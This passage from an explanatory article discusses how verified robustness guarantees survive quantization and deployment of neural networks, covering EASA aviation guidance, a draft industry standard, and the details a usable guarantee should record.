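None of these works reports a proof about the arithmetic a language model executes. *ProCerDCL* includes three text classifiers based on the small language models BERT and DistilBERT, but it only estimates how often random word substitutions change their answers. Murray's theory does not yet cover residual connections or activation functions whose own computation involves rounding, and language models normally use both.

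### What aviation guidance asks for

Aviation regulators have started to address the step from a trained network to the one that runs on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second and current issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024.

Under this guidance, an applicant should document any optimisation after training that may affect the model's behaviour, and assess its effect. The guidance names quantization as an example. The applicant should also set tolerances for differences between the trained model's outputs and the implemented model's. EASA lets an applicant change the arithmetic during implementation, for example to a fixed-point format, but only if this does not affect behaviour or performance beyond those tolerances. Otherwise, the applicant has to take the change back to the training stage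 and verify it there.

Two further objectives concern the final system. The applicant should verify that no conversion or optimisation has "adversely altered the defined model properties", which EASA expects to require specific methods such as formal verification. The applicant should also identify differences, including in mathematical libraries, between the training platform and the one used to verify the implemented model, and assess their possible effects. The second objective does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties on the target platform. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations, as are certificates for single ε-balls.

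Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are developing a more detailed industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. They planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), which appeared that month, still lists it as under development. EASA is also turning its own guidance into rules. It opened a consultation on a first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

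Valot and colleagues, at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, write that the draft standard requires an unambiguous description of the trained model and an implementation that preserves the meaning of that description. Engineers then don't have to repeat on the device all the verification they did after training. The draft and EASA's guidance apply only to systems whose failure would have comparatively limited consequences, which aviation classifies as "major" or "minor".

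The draft leaves the method open, and Valot and colleagues propose one that follows the same logic as the margin rule. The trained model has to meet each performance requirement by some margin, and engineers then show that the implemented model's outputs differ from the trained model's by too little to break any requirement. However, Valot and colleagues measure the difference only on a test dataset, so the method can show that accuracy survives on those samples but not that robustness survives throughout a ball.

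### What a guarantee should name

A usable guarantee should let someone else determine whether it applies to their network, which takes six pieces of information.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| file | a cryptographic hash of the exact file that goes on the device |
| number format | the bit-width, scale and zero point of every layer, the accumulator width, the rounding and overflow rules, and any layers left in floating point |
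| runtime | the compiler and runtime versions, their settings, the chip and the batch size |
| input grid | the values an input can take, and every preprocessing step before the network |
| ε | the radius, its unit, the measure of distance, and the inputs at the centres of the balls |
| verifier | its name and version, the arithmetic it assumes, and whether the result is a proof or a statistical statement with a certain confidence |

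A complete guarantee might then read: "In the file with this hash, run by this version of the runtime on this chip, every image with whole-number pixels from 0 to 255 that differs from test image 17 by at most two grey levels per pixel is classified as a 7. This verifier proved it for 8-bit integer arithmetic with 32-bit accumulators and rounding to nearest." Without the sentence about arithmetic, a reader could not tell whether the proof was about the integer network or a real-valued network with the same weights.

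The recorded format also lets an engineer test whether the guarantee applies to the device. The engineer can run a few thousand inputs through both the device and the verifier's model of it, and compare the stored integers after every layer. Integer arithmetic is reproducible, so they should match exactly. A single mismatch shows that the proof describes a different network. A perfect match does not rule out differences on other inputs, but the test would quickly expose most of the likely mistakes, such as a different rounding rule or a layer left in floating point. The engineer should repeat the test after every update to the compiler or runtime, because an update can change the arithmetic even when the model file stays the same.
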